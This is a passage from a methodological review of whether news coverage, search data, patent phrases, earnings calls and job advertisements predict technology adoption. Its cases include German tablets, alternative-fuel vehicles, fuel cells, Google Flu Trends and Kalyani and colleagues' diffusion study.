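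Few people had a tablet when coverage peaked. In December 2012, 17% of Germans aged 14 to 65 owned one, according to a survey of about 1,000 people in IP Deutschland's *Endgeräte Trends 2013*. The marketing news site ClickZ cites Bitkom figures showing that 13% of people aged 14 and over used a tablet in late 2012 and 26% did about a year later. Bitkom's *6 von 10 Bundesbürgern nutzen einen Tablet-Computer* (2020) reports that 58% of people aged 16 and over used one at least now and then by January 2020. The surveys differ in their age groups and questions, but the figures for late 2012 are about a quarter of the 2020 level. If coverage had risen and fallen with the number of new users, at least half of the eventual users would have had a tablet by then.

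Ownership kept growing long after the coverage fell. The figures below come from Destatis, the federal statistical office. *Ausstattung privater Haushalte mit ausgewählten Gebrauchsgütern* (2016) covers 2015 and 2016, and *Ausstattung privater Haushalte mit Informations- und Kommunikationstechnik* (2022) covers the later years.

| 1 January | Households with a tablet | Tablets per 100 households |
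|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 31.8% | 39.1 |
| 2016 | 37.6% | 48.0 |
| 2017 | 42.6% | 55.8 |
| 2018 | 47.5% | 62.0 |
| 2019 | 48.4% | 64.6 |
| 2020 | 51.0% | 69.0 |
| 2021 | 53.2% | 73.5 |
| 2022 | 55.0% | 77.9 |

The 2018 figures come from a separate survey that includes the self-employed, whom the yearly survey leaves out. This may be why growth seems to stall between 2018 and 2019.

When Lenz and Winker's corpus ended in December 2016, 42.6% of households had a tablet, a little over three quarters of the 2022 level. Growth then slowed from about five points a year to about two. Their conclusion that adoption was almost complete was somewhat premature. But the line had started falling steeply years earlier, so someone who applied the same rule in 2013 would have concluded that tablets had nearly finished spreading when only about a quarter of Germans used one.

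The sales figures fit the hump better than the news coverage does. Household tablet ownership passed half its 2022 level before January 2015, probably during 2014, when consumer sales also peaked. Coverage had peaked two to four years earlier. That peak may have been an early sign that sales would peak, which would be useful to a manufacturer, but coverage was a poor measure of how many people had a tablet. Data from one technology can't show whether the gap would be similar for others.

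Tablet sales in Germany fell after 2014, but Germans still bought millions a year. For 2016, Bitkom's *In diesem Jahr werden 24 Millionen Smartphones verkauft* (2017) reports sales of 6.7 million tablets, while gfu (2017), a trade body for consumer electronics, reports just under 4.8 million, down 21.8% in a year. Bitkom's figure is probably higher because it includes purchases by businesses. Bitkom's president said that people had dismissed tablets too early, and although Bitkom represents the industry, later sales support this claim. Consumers bought 4.1 million tablets in 2025, according to gfu's *Home Electronic Market Index* (2026), about twice as many as all buyers bought in 2011.

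Coverage probably fell first because journalists write about what is new. Heise had more to report while manufacturers were bringing out their first tablets than after the devices had become ordinary household goods.

Heise's readers may also have adopted tablets earlier than the public. In September 2011, 25% of firms in Germany's information industry, which includes IT, media and consulting companies, already gave tablets to their staff, according to *Information Industry*, a survey by the economic research centre ZEW. Lenz and Winker at one point define the population in which an innovation spreads as the news site's users, and a peak around 2012 may be about right for that group. But they also say they want to measure diffusion in a country, and the peak in coverage came too early for Germany as a whole.

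### The virtual reality forecast

The forecast that virtual reality coverage would peak in 2018 or 2019 is based on the trend in coverage at the end of 2016. When rising coverage begins to level off, it may be close to its peak or about to rise again.

Smoothing makes the line even harder to judge, because a smoothed line can keep rising for months after coverage has started to fall. In a common version of the 12-month average, the smoothed value moves about 15% of the way toward each new month's share. If the smoothed value is 0.60% and the actual share has just dropped from 1.0% to 0.8%, the smoothed value still rises to 0.63%. Virtual reality may therefore already have been past its peak when it seemed to be approaching one.

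There are some hints that demand for virtual reality was weak. Deloitte's *Global Mobile Consumer Survey 2017* (2017), which covered mobile phone users in Germany, put the technology under a heading that called for new impetus. Six years after the later of the two forecast dates, Bitkom's *Die Zukunft der Consumer Technology 2025* (2025) was still examining how open Germans were to it. This evidence is about demand, so establishing when coverage peaked would require a count of Heise's articles since 2016.

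Even with a correct forecast of the peak in coverage, we would not know how many people use headsets. Lenz and Winker would interpret a steep fall in coverage as a sign that virtual reality had nearly finished spreading. But when coverage of tablets began to fall, most of their eventual users had not yet started using them. Coverage would also fall if journalists lost interest because few people were buying headsets.

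## When heavy news coverage did not lead to adoption: alternative-fuel vehicles

News coverage of tablets fell years before most of their eventual users had one. By contrast, newspapers wrote about several alternative-fuel vehicles for years, but hardly anyone bought them. These vehicles are also a better test of whether news coverage predicts adoption than a few famous gadgets, because records of both coverage and sales exist for the ones that failed.

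### Seven technologies in one newspaper

Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016), in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*, tracked *New York Times* coverage of seven technologies from 1980 to 2013: methanol, natural gas, biofuels, hydrogen, hybrids, plug-in hybrids and battery electric cars. They counted articles rather than fitting a topic model. They searched for words such as "ethanol" or "fuel cell" in articles that also contained "car", "vehicle" or "truck", which returned 9,310 results. Most of these were short items or passing mentions, so they dropped articles of under 300 words and those that didn't use the search term in the first 200 words. This left 1,549 articles, of which 963 remained after they removed irrelevant ones by hand.

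Five coders then marked every statement about a benefit or drawback as positive or negative. Melton and colleagues call a period "hype" when the number of articles and the share of positive statements both rise, whether or not the claims were true. The coders agreed with one another 86% to 92% of the time. But their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.35 to 0.57, so the measure of tone is less reliable than the article counts.

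| Technology | Period of hype | Share of new US cars and light trucks, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 1988–1989 | 0.0% |
| Natural gas | 1989–1993 | 0.5% |
| Plug-in electric | 1993–1995, and again from 2008 | 0.7% (2014) |
| Hydrogen | 1999–2008 | 0.0% |
| Hybrid | 2003–2010 | 2.9% |
| Biofuel | 2004–2008 | 12.2% |

Coverage of electric cars rose from about one article a year in the 1980s to 25 in 1994. General Motors had unveiled an electric prototype in 1990, and California had ordered carmakers to make 2% of their sales there emission-free by 1998. In 1996 the carmakers persuaded California to relax the rule. General Motors built barely 1,000 of the production model, the EV-1, and later scrapped most of them.

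Hydrogen coverage peaked at 11 articles in 2003, biofuel coverage at 20 in both 2006 and 2007, and the second wave of electric-vehicle coverage at 67 in 2011. These counts are small. Eleven articles a year is less than one a month, so a single interested reporter could have changed the hydrogen trend. Total coverage of the technologies rose about 40-fold between the early 1980s and 2008–2013, but its share of the newspaper's articles rose only about 20-fold, so part of the growth came from a larger archive.

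The technologies with the most news coverage did not sell best. Plug-in cars had more than three times the peak coverage of biofuels but about a seventeenth of the market share. The biofuel market share overstates biofuel use because it counts flex-fuel vehicles. These can run on petrol or a blend with up to 85% ethanol, and their owners mostly bought petrol. Biofuels supplied 4.7% of the energy used in US transport.

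### The same vehicles in 2026

Melton and colleagues thought it too early to judge the second electric wave. Electric cars have since become a mass product. People bought more than 20 million in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The share was nearly 55% in China, 28% in Europe and just under 10% in the United States. Because cars last for many years, the IEA estimates that only about 5% of those on the world's roads are electric. In *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026), the agency expects 29% of new cars to be electric in 2026. Sales in the first ten months reached 17.5 million, up 5% on the year before, according to AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026).

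The United States has moved the other way since its federal tax credit ended in September 2025. Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) reports sales of 262,649 electric vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total in a year. But EconoTimes' *U.S. New Light-Duty Vehicle Sales Tilt Toward Conventional Hybrids* (2026) puts battery electric vehicles at only 6% of the market that quarter, down from 10% a year earlier. Conventional hybrids had 16%, more than five times their share in 2013, even though the hype about them had ended in 2010.

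Hydrogen fuel-cell vehicles have not been widely adopted. Worldwide sales in 2025 were 16,011, or about one for every 1,250 electric cars (Asia Business Daily, *"Surprise Rebound in China"...Fuel Cell Vehicle Market to Grow 24.4% in 2025*). Nearly half were commercial vehicles in China (electrive, *Global H₂ vehicle sales rise by nearly 25%*, 2026). The highest annual sales so far were 20,704, in 2022 (newmobility.news, *SNE Research*, 2024).

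A forecaster who backed the most-covered technology in 1994 would have chosen electric cars, which carmakers later scrapped. By 2000 the same forecaster would have written off electric cars, also wrongly. Backing them in 2011 would have worked, at least outside the United States. The second wave of coverage was larger than the first, but by then the newspaper was writing much more about alternative vehicles in general. A better sign, though one that is easy to pick out in hindsight, may have been that more than a dozen carmakers released over 20 plug-in production models between 2010 and 2013, whereas the 1990s had produced mainly prototypes.

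### Why the number of articles misleads

One reason is that news outlets report the same thing. When the market research firm SNE Research released its fuel-cell figures for 2025, electrive and Asia Business Daily both reported them, including Hyundai's 6,861 vehicles and Toyota's 1,168. A news corpus would contain several articles about one set of measurements. Melton and colleagues found similar trends in the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*, which suggests that the *New York Times* was typical of the American press. But newspapers use the same agencies and follow each other's coverage, so their agreement doesn't represent three independent judgements that a technology matters.

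Announcements of plans and funding also produce bursts of coverage, even though they don't show that anyone is using the technology. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors each promised to have hydrogen vehicles for sale by 2004, and Toyota and Honda made similar promises in 2001. In 2003, the year hydrogen coverage peaked, President George W. Bush proposed $1.3 billion for hydrogen research.

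*On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compared hybrids with fuel-cell cars and found that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology needs new infrastructure. Nobody will build hydrogen filling stations without believing that the cars are coming. Hybrids use existing petrol stations, so their makers can sell them without first persuading anyone to build infrastructure. If this holds more widely, news coverage is biased toward technologies that are further from the market.

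Counts of news articles do not separate favorable coverage from unfavorable. Negative statements about electric cars increased after 2010, as reporters wrote about high prices, weak sales and fires after crashes, and the number of articles peaked in 2011. The newmobility.news report that hydrogen sales were falling would add one to a count of hydrogen articles. A topic model has the same weakness, because articles praising fuel cells and articles dismissing them use much the same vocabulary.

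Finally, Heise's tablet coverage suggested that a technology gets less news coverage once it works. The hybrids' later growth fits this pattern, but none of these studies counted articles about hybrids after 2013.

### The hype cycle

The best-known account of these waves is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn of the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It plots expectations against time. Expectations rise after a trigger, such as a prototype, to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover slowly along a "slope of enlightenment" and reach a "plateau of productivity" when the technology is in ordinary use. Gartner's analysts place technologies along the curve each year.

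The standard curve is flawed as a forecast because it shows every technology recovering. Melton and colleagues drew a version with branches, in which a technology in the trough may go on to wide adoption, fade away or start a new cycle. This is more accurate, but it means that a technology's position in the trough doesn't help predict what comes next. Electric cars were in the trough in 1999. Hydrogen cars were there in 2009, when the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, told Congress that they were unlikely to reach a mass market within 20 years. Seventeen years later his judgement still looks right, and he could not have reached it from a chart of news coverage.

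Few technologies seem to complete the hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, Mullany found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner identified early and that then moved through the stages roughly as expected. Many appeared for only one year. Gartner's analysts may have dropped technologies for editorial reasons, so the review tests their placements as much as the curve. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that the patterns for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity varied greatly.

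The curve is also easy to see in data that would fit other explanations. The British innovation foundation Nesta counted *Guardian* articles that mentioned heat pumps, which heat buildings by drawing warmth from the air or ground. Coverage rose briefly around 2008, fell, and later rose again. Nesta's *Innovation Sweet Spots* interprets this pattern as a technology approaching the curve's plateau of productivity. The electric car's two waves of coverage had a similar shape, and in 2008 nobody could have told from the number of articles whether the second was a recovery or another false start.

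### Money that followed the coverage

The main argument for treating news coverage as a signal of adoption is that coverage can help bring adoption about. Investors and ministers read newspapers, and companies can raise money more easily for a technology that is widely expected to succeed. Fuel cells for heating and powering buildings are a good case for studying this because researchers tracked what happened after coverage collapsed.

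Ruef and Markard (2005) counted articles on fuel cells in national German-language newspapers from 1994 to 2004. Coverage began to rise quickly in 1997, peaked in 2001 and then fell steeply. At the peak, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles on fuel cells in a year, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Reporters described a "power station in the cellar" that would soon be on sale. Some manufacturers missed their launch date of 2001, but the newspapers continued to predict success for a while.

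By 2003, newspapers were reporting less favorable figures for fuel cells. A fuel-cell system cost €20,000 to €50,000 per kilowatt, and the head of the heating company Vaillant said that would have to fall to about €1,000 for it to compete. The system lasted about two years, compared with 20 for an ordinary boiler. The press no longer expected a market launch before 2010.

Work on the technology continued after news coverage fell. Ruef and Markard counted the days of specialist conferences on fuel cells, which peaked in 2002, a year after the news coverage, and then declined only moderately. Organisers plan conferences up to two years ahead, which may explain the later peak but not why activity stayed high. Around 2000, several European boiler makers had entered the field, where only two had been active before. From 2002 onward, new funding programmes appeared across Germany, until almost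 every federal state had one for hydrogen and fuel cells. Projects with fixed budgets carried on, and people still believed in a future hydrogen economy, although they had stopped expecting quick sales.

Ruef and Markard think coverage and activity probably reinforced each other until 2001, but they concede that the fall in coverage could simply reflect the press's short attention span. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) similarly concludes that the hydrogen hype set off a real race to innovate, and that the disappointment did the most damage where nobody had turned the expectations into lasting institutions and commitments. In *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (2012), Konrad, Markard and colleagues report that organisations differ in how strongly they react to such swings.

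In the United States, hydrogen funding and news coverage rose and fell together. The Department of Energy's yearly spending on hydrogen and fuel cells rose from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007, then fell by more than two thirds by 2013. This doesn't establish that coverage attracted the money, because funding announcements are themselves news, and hydrogen prototypes were already common before coverage peaked, with about 15 a year from 1999 to 2003. Melton and colleagues decline to say whether hype helped or harmed innovation overall.

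Even if coverage brings in money, the money may not lead to adoption. The department's 2007 hydrogen budget was more than twice its 2010 budget of $142 million for plug-in vehicles, although plug-in vehicles and batteries also received $2.4 billion in stimulus funds. Sulzer Hexis, a Swiss company and one of the two pioneers of fuel-cell heating, was about to close in late 2005, although almost every German state had a programme for the technology by then. Coverage predicted increased activity by researchers and companies better than it predicted use.

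### Searches that rose without the flu

Lenz and Winker tested technology news against Google searches. Searches seem closer to behaviour than articles are, because a person has to be interested enough to type a query. But searches can also rise for unrelated reasons, as Google found with Google Flu Trends, a service it launched in 2008 to estimate how many Americans had flu.

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) compared 50 million common search terms with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. It kept the 45 terms that together matched the figures best. The CDC's figures took one to two weeks to appear, whereas Google could count searches within about a day.

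With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance or because they share a season with the flu. The team had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand, since the basketball season also runs through the winter. In 2009 the service underestimated the first wave of swine flu, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised the method. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that later estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and about double the CDC's figure at one point in the winter of 2012–13.

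Google's researchers blamed heavy news coverage of that winter's flu, which led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes to Google's search page. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes would have produced more flu searches from the same number of patients. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

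Lazer and colleagues also built a simple forecast for comparison, using two-week-old CDC figures and the time of year. Studies of technology news usually lack such a comparison.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both together | 0.232 |

The searches alone were less accurate than the old official figures, but adding them to those figures cut the error by a quarter. A signal that is misleading on its own can still add information that the other data lack. Lazer and colleagues could correct the searches because the CDC's figures gave them a regular measure of the outcome.

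### News beside grants and investment

Nesta tried a combination of this kind on green technologies, comparing public research grants, private investment in companies, *Guardian* articles and House of Commons debates. The team used LDA and a similar program, top2vec, to find relevant grants and companies, then refined the results with keywords and checked all the heating projects by hand. They searched for news and debates by keyword, and for heat pumps and hydrogen heating they also analysed the content to remove false matches (Nesta, *Section 3*).

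The team sorted each technology by its size and growth in each source. Size was the yearly average for 2016–2020, and growth compared the average for 2018–2020 with the average for 2014–2016.

| | Below the median size | Above the median size |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | Emerging | Hot |
| Shrinking | Dormant | Stabilising |

These labels are relative to the median, so about half of any group of technologies will count as large, even if all of them are tiny. One big grant can also change a label. If a technology received £1 million a year from 2014 to 2019 and £10 million in 2020, its growth would be 300%. Nesta reports that funding for projects mentioning heat pumps rose about eightfold between 2016 and 2020, and attributes the rise to several large projects.

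The *Guardian* published five times as many articles on hydrogen energy in 2020 as in 2016, and mentions of hydrogen heating had doubled since 2017. The news alone would not have shown that hydrogen heating was only "emerging" in research funding, while heat pumps were "hot". Nesta warned that excitement about hydrogen boilers, which still had to be proven in trials, could distract households from heat pumps that already worked.

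Low-carbon heating as a whole received about 20% of the research funding for the green technologies in the study but only 4% of the private investment. The low share could mean that investors saw no market yet. It could also reflect gaps in the data, because the investment database had amounts for only 23% of the companies Nesta had identified and leaves out what established manufacturers spend internally. In Nesta's *Section 4*, two analysts from the energy research firm BloombergNEF call the combination of sources novel and recommend studying innovation inside large companies next.

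None of the four sources records how many homes have a heat pump. Another outside expert, Olamide Oguntoye of the Tony Blair Institute, noted that Britain was far behind the Scandinavian countries in installing them, partly because of the price of electricity and because people's gas boilers worked perfectly well. Nesta acknowledged that it had not tested whether its labels predict anything. A test would need labels from an earlier date, such as 2010, and a count of installations in the following years. In its 2025 review of heating trends, Nesta relied on expert judgement to decide how important each trend was and how soon it would matter.

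## Following technology phrases from patents to job advertisements

Job advertisements are closer to actual use than papers, patents or news, because an employer who asks for experience with a technology usually uses it already or is building it. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,286 technologies from US patents into about 200 million online job advertisements. It found that new technologies come from a few places, and that the related jobs spread slowly to other regions and to less educated workers. The final version, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, has the same main findings.

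The project grew from covering 20 technologies in an early paper by Tahoun and co-authors to 29 in *The Diffusion of Disruptive Technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021).

### From 17 million phrases to 1,286 technologies

Kalyani and colleagues began with the full text of about 3 million patents that US inventors applied for between 1976 and 2014. They removed words such as "of" and "the", then listed every two-word phrase that appeared at least twice in the same patent. To keep only new language, they dropped every phrase that appeared in a collection of books, magazines and newspapers from before 1970.

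They then kept only the phrases from influential patents. They divided each patent's citations by the average for its field and year, so a patent with 20 citations counts as 2 if the average is 10. A phrase stayed if the scores of the patents containing it added up to at least 1,000, which would take 500 patents that each count as 2.

Many of the remaining phrases, such as "carbon footprint" and "performance metrics", did not name technologies, so Kalyani and colleagues looked each phrase up on Wikipedia. They kept a phrase if its page had section headings typical of technologies, such as "applications" or "uses", and none typical of problems or management, such as "symptoms" or "business model". They merged phrases that led to the same page, so "cell phone" and "mobile telephone" both count as the mobile phone.

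Finally, they gave each phrase an emergence year, the first year in which it had reached 100 citation-weighted patents and after which it grew by at least 10% a year for five years. They dropped phrases that never met both conditions.

| Filter | What remained |
|---|---|
| At least twice in one patent | 17 million phrases |
| Not in use before 1970 | 1.5 million phrases |
| In highly cited patents | 36,563 phrases |
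| Wikipedia page about a technology | 4,277 phrases (2,746 technologies) |
| Five years of fast patent growth | 1,899 phrases (1,286 technologies) |

The Wikipedia filter let through some phrases that don't name technologies, such as "adverse event", a medical term for harm during treatment, and "Selective Service System", the agency that registers Americans for military conscription. Members of the team checked the 276 technologies that companies discussed most and removed 63. The main results changed little after the removal.

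Kalyani and colleagues searched 321,373 earnings calls from 2002 to 2019 to find out which technologies mattered to business. In these calls, executives of listed companies present quarterly results and answer investors' questions. The researchers used the calls only to rank the technologies and did not drop those that companies never mentioned.

| Earnings calls that mention the technology | Technologies | Average job advertisements per technology, 2010–2019 |
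|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 276 | 141,633 |
| 10 to 99 | 413 | 26,128 |
| 0 to 9 | 597 | 1,165 |

The top group, which Kalyani and colleagues call "disruptive", accounts for 77% of the 51 million job advertisements they report for all the technologies. Adding up the counts for every phrase also gives 51 million, so an advertisement that mentions both a smartphone and a laptop seems to count twice.

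### Machine learning, step by step

Two phrases in the patents, "machine learning" and "learning algorithm", led to Wikipedia's page on machine learning. Specialists had used the term since about 1959, but it was rare enough in everyday English to pass the 1970 test. Its emergence year was 1992, according to the tables.

Kalyani and colleagues then looked for the technology's pioneer locations, the urban areas that together filed at least half of the patents in the ten years after emergence. New York had 24%, Seattle 13%, San Jose 12% and San Francisco 9%. Companies later mentioned the technology in well over 100 earnings calls. In April 2018, for example, the financial services company Donnelley told investors that machine learning would help it tag financial reports more efficiently.

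The share of job advertisements that mentioned machine learning was highest for computer and information research scientists, at least 41%. It was only 1.5% for developers of software applications, but there were almost 7 million advertisements for these developers, so they account for about 104,000 mentions, compared with roughly 73,000 for the research scientists.

### Why phrases suit this job better than topics

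A phrase search finds uses of technology in these advertisements that a topic model would have trouble detecting. Kalyani and colleagues quote an advertisement for a cinema worker who will sell tickets using a "smart tablet". Most of its words would be about customers and cinemas, so LDA would give it almost no weight on a tablet topic, even though it clearly describes someone using a tablet at work.

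A phrase can also link different collections. "Machine learning" is written the same way in a patent, an earnings call and a job advertisement, and anyone can check a match by reading the passage. By contrast, the comparisons of grants, papers and patents showed that a topic model fitted to several sources tends to reflect the vocabulary of the largest one.

Kalyani and colleagues chose two-word phrases because single words are more ambiguous. "Cloud" may refer to the weather, for example, while "cloud computing" rarely does. But two-word phrases miss technologies with one-word names. Bluetooth and mRNA appeared only when the researchers added single words, which also produced false matches such as "billable".

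Two-word phrases can still be ambiguous. The phrases for facial recognition included "recognition system" and "recognition software", and the occupation with the highest share of advertisements containing them was marriage and family therapist, at 1.8%. Few therapists probably needed facial recognition, and some of the advertisements may have referred to dictation software.

### What a job advertisement measures

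Companies often describe themselves at the beginning and end of a job advertisement, so Kalyani and colleagues ignored the first and last 50 words. They then read 1,000 randomly chosen advertisements that mentioned a technology, and in 91% of them the technology was part of the job.

Only the 55% of advertisements in which the employee would use the technology are evidence of adoption. In 36%, the employee would help to develop or produce it. An advertisement for an engineer to design self-driving cars, for example, shows that a company is investing in them, perhaps years before anyone can buy one.

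Job advertisements are a poor measure of how many consumers use a technology. Advertisements for electronics engineers and electrical engineers were the most likely to mention hybrid cars, at 0.2% for each occupation. Driving a hybrid doesn't require a new job, so hybrids' growing share of US car sales would hardly show up in job advertisements.

A few employers' wording may also affect the results. Advertisements for car window installers were the most likely to mention smartphones (28.5%) and also the most likely to mention personal computers (26.7%). These installers are unlikely to use computers more than accountants do. More likely, one or two large repair chains put the same text into thousands of advertisements.

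Kalyani and colleagues list three further limits. An advertisement describes an open position, which the employer may never fill. The data don't include jobs that a technology destroys. And employers stop mentioning a technology once everyone has it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". So a falling count may be a sign of success, as it was when German news coverage of tablets declined.

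### How hiring spreads between regions

The development of new technologies is highly concentrated geographically. Silicon Valley accounts for 28.7% of the pioneer locations of the disruptive technologies, and the cities from Boston to Washington for 27.6%. The published abstract gives the total, 56%, as a share of technologies, but it is a share of all pairs of a phrase and a location, because a phrase has about six pioneer locations on average.

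To measure how hiring spreads, Kalyani and colleagues calculated for each of 917 urban areas

$$N = \frac{\text{the area's share of the technology's advertisements}}{\text{the area's share of all advertisements}}$$

An area with 6% of machine learning advertisements and 2% of all advertisements scores 3. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of these scores divided by their mean, measures concentration. It is zero if every area has its proportional share and rises as advertisements for the technology become more concentrated in particular areas.

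In the estimate that followed each technology over time, the coefficient started at 8.27 and fell by 0.153 a year. At that rate, it would reach zero after 54 years. The estimate that compared technologies of different ages gave 82 years for the disruptive group. Three other measures of concentration gave between 51 and 85 years.

These figures show how slow the spread is, but they are a weak basis for predicting when it will end. The advertisements cover only ten years, and the 54-year estimate extends a straight line far beyond that period. Kalyani and colleagues also tried a curve for the disruptive technologies and found that the coefficient falls more slowly as a technology ages. On that curve, it would level off at around 3 after almost 40 years and never reach zero. Zero may be the wrong benchmark, since even college graduates are unevenly spread, with a coefficient of 2.9. The straight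 line would reach that level after 35 years.

Part of the decline may also come from growth in the number of advertisements. A technology with 100 advertisements must be absent from at least 817 of the 917 areas, even if demand for it is spread evenly, but this effect shrinks as the number of advertisements rises. Kalyani and colleagues reduced it by giving less weight to technologies with few advertisements.

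In the emergence year, pioneer locations score an estimated 1.08 higher than other areas, which is roughly twice the normal amount of hiring. This advantage would disappear after about 34 years. It would last 41 years for occupations in which more than 60% of workers have a college education, and 28 years for those in which less than 30% do.

Jobs using a technology also spread faster than jobs developing or producing it. The coefficient fell by about 3.5% a year for use and 1.8% for development and production. Kalyani and colleagues separated the two groups with a list of keywords, such as "to design". The list was right for only 68% of the use advertisements and 63% of the others. These errors mix the groups, so the real difference is probably larger.

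Hiring spread across companies almost as fast as across regions, at 1.6% a year. The rate across industries was 0.4%, too small to distinguish from zero. A technology could therefore spread to new regions without spreading to new industries. *How do new technologies diffuse*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2026, says adoption takes time partly because users may need new skills and businesses may have to reorganise their work or even change their business model.

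### Less educated workers, slowly

Kalyani and colleagues estimate that 57.1% of the jobs connected with a disruptive technology require a college degree in the year the technology emerges. By comparison, 30.3% of American workers had a college degree in 2015. The share of these jobs requiring a degree falls by 0.23 percentage points a year, to 50.2% after 30 years.

Each percentage is the average, across a technology's advertisements, of the 2015 share of college-educated workers in the advertised occupation. It does not use the requirements in the advertisements. If half of a technology's advertisements are in an occupation where 80% of workers have a college education and half are in one where 20% do, the technology scores 50%. The decline therefore means that hiring moved toward occupations with smaller shares of college-educated workers. A change in what one occupation requires would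 not affect the percentages.

When Kalyani and colleagues followed individual technologies, the decline was faster, at 0.49 percentage points a year from a starting level of 63.9%, or about 0.8% a year in relative terms. But the average skill level of all advertisements in the database fell by about 0.7% a year over the same period, so most of the 0.8% decline may have nothing to do with the technologies. Kalyani and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't separate the effect of a technology's age from that of the calendar year, because the two increase together.

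The comparison between older and younger technologies is more convincing, because the gap remained at 0.22 points for each year of age after adjustment for the calendar year. The gap is still small compared with the differences between technologies. Age explains less than 2% of the variation in skill level, so it does little to predict who will work with a technology.

Kalyani and colleagues find that about a quarter of the shift in hiring toward less educated workers disappears when they account for the shrinking share of research, development and production jobs. Accounting for training requirements makes no difference. They tentatively conclude that the shift happens because technologies become standardised and easier to use.

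The estimated fall in pay is smaller in the later version. ITIF (2021), a US think tank on technology policy, reported from the 2021 version that average pay in jobs using a new technology falls by 15% in the technology's first decade. In the 2023 version, average pay starts at $75,521 and falls by $505 a year, or 6.7% over ten years. This figure is also based on each occupation's average pay in 2015. The 2023 version covers more technologies, which may explain much of the difference and makes its lower figure safer to use.

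### The missing years between invention and hiring

An early indicator would be most useful if it showed how long hiring takes to follow invention. The data can't show this delay because the advertisements in the main analysis begin in 2010, after all the technologies had emerged. A phrase needs five years of growth after its emergence year, and the patents end in 2014, so the latest possible emergence year is 2009.

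Most of the technologies were much older by then. Half of the phrases had emerged by 1991, and three quarters by 1994. Machine learning had emerged 18 years before the advertisement data begin, so the advertisements can't show whether companies started hiring for it in 1995 or 2005. The 57.1% for the emergence year is also an estimate. Kalyani and colleagues calculated it by extending the trend among older technologies back to year zero.

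### Could anyone have used it as a forecast?

Kalyani and colleagues aim to describe how technologies spread, and they don't present their method as a forecast. Of 1,286 technologies, 276 (21%) became disruptive, but that share isn't the chance that a new phrase in a patent will succeed.

Each filter removes failures. A phrase that appeared in 50 patents around 1990 and then faded would not have 1,000 weighted citations, and probably would not have a Wikipedia page. It would also be dropped if its patents never grew by 10% a year for five years. The real number of early candidates is unknown, but suppose 1,000 phrases looked equally promising in 1990, 100 of them passed all the filters, and 21 became disruptive. The success rate in the final list would be 21%, but the chance of picking a disruptive one in 1990 would have been 2.1%.

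The filters also use information from later years. Kalyani and colleagues counted citations up to 2018, and Wikipedia didn't exist until 2001. They also smoothed the patent counts with a centred five-year average. The growth that dates machine learning's emergence to 1992 therefore includes patents from as late as 1999, so an analyst in 1992 could not have known that it had emerged.

Earnings calls look more promising as a signal. The number of calls that mention a technology is closely related to the number of job advertisements that do, with an R² of 57% on logarithmic scales. A technology with ten times as many advertisements was mentioned in about three times as many calls. This match is much closer than that between newspaper coverage and sales of alternative-fuel vehicles. But the calls run from 2002 to 2019 and the advertisements from 2010 to 2019, so executives may have been talking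 about technologies that their companies were already hiring for.

Researchers could run a fairer test with the existing data. They could take every new phrase in patents filed by 2000, including those that later vanished, and record its patent growth up to that year. They could then test whether adding data from earnings calls between 2002 and 2009 improves a forecast of job advertisements in 2015 based on patent growth and the number of advertisements in 2010. This would also give the odds that a phrase just starting to appear will spread to job advertisements.

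### Mentions of AI and use of AI

A method that looks for new phrases can miss a technology that people discussed long before it worked well. The list of 276 disruptive technologies includes machine learning and neural networks but not "artificial intelligence", possibly because writers already used that phrase before 1970. "Electric car" is also missing, perhaps for the same reason.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured companies' AI adoption from 180 million job vacancies and the job histories of 535 million people. Unlike vacancies, job histories show whom a company employed. But both sources work best for finding companies with AI specialists. A law firm whose staff use a chatbot every day may never have advertised for AI skills, and a company with a large AI laboratory may use little AI in its own offices.

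Business surveys avoid this problem because companies report whether they use AI, but the results are hard to compare with earnings calls. Only listed companies hold these calls, whereas most businesses are small. If 60% of listed companies mentioned AI and 20% of all businesses used it, the gap would not show that executives were exaggerating, because large companies may use it more. A fair comparison would cover the same companies in the same months and count statements about using AI separately from those about selling it or planning to adopt it.

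Newer data make such comparisons easier for job advertisements. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate*, extracted tools, technologies, wages and skills from more than 155 million US advertisements. They describe monthly figures by occupation, state and industry from 2015 to 2025, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. With survey answers for the same industries, researchers could test whether advertisements that mention AI increase before AI use does, and whether adding the advertisement data improves on a forecast from earlier survey answers alone.

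## Finding weak signals before a topic has formed

A phrase search finds a technology only once many documents use the same words for it, and a topic model needs a group of similar documents before it can form a topic. The growth forecasts for research communities met their target only for communities with at least 20 papers a year, and specialists usually know about a subject by the time it is that large.

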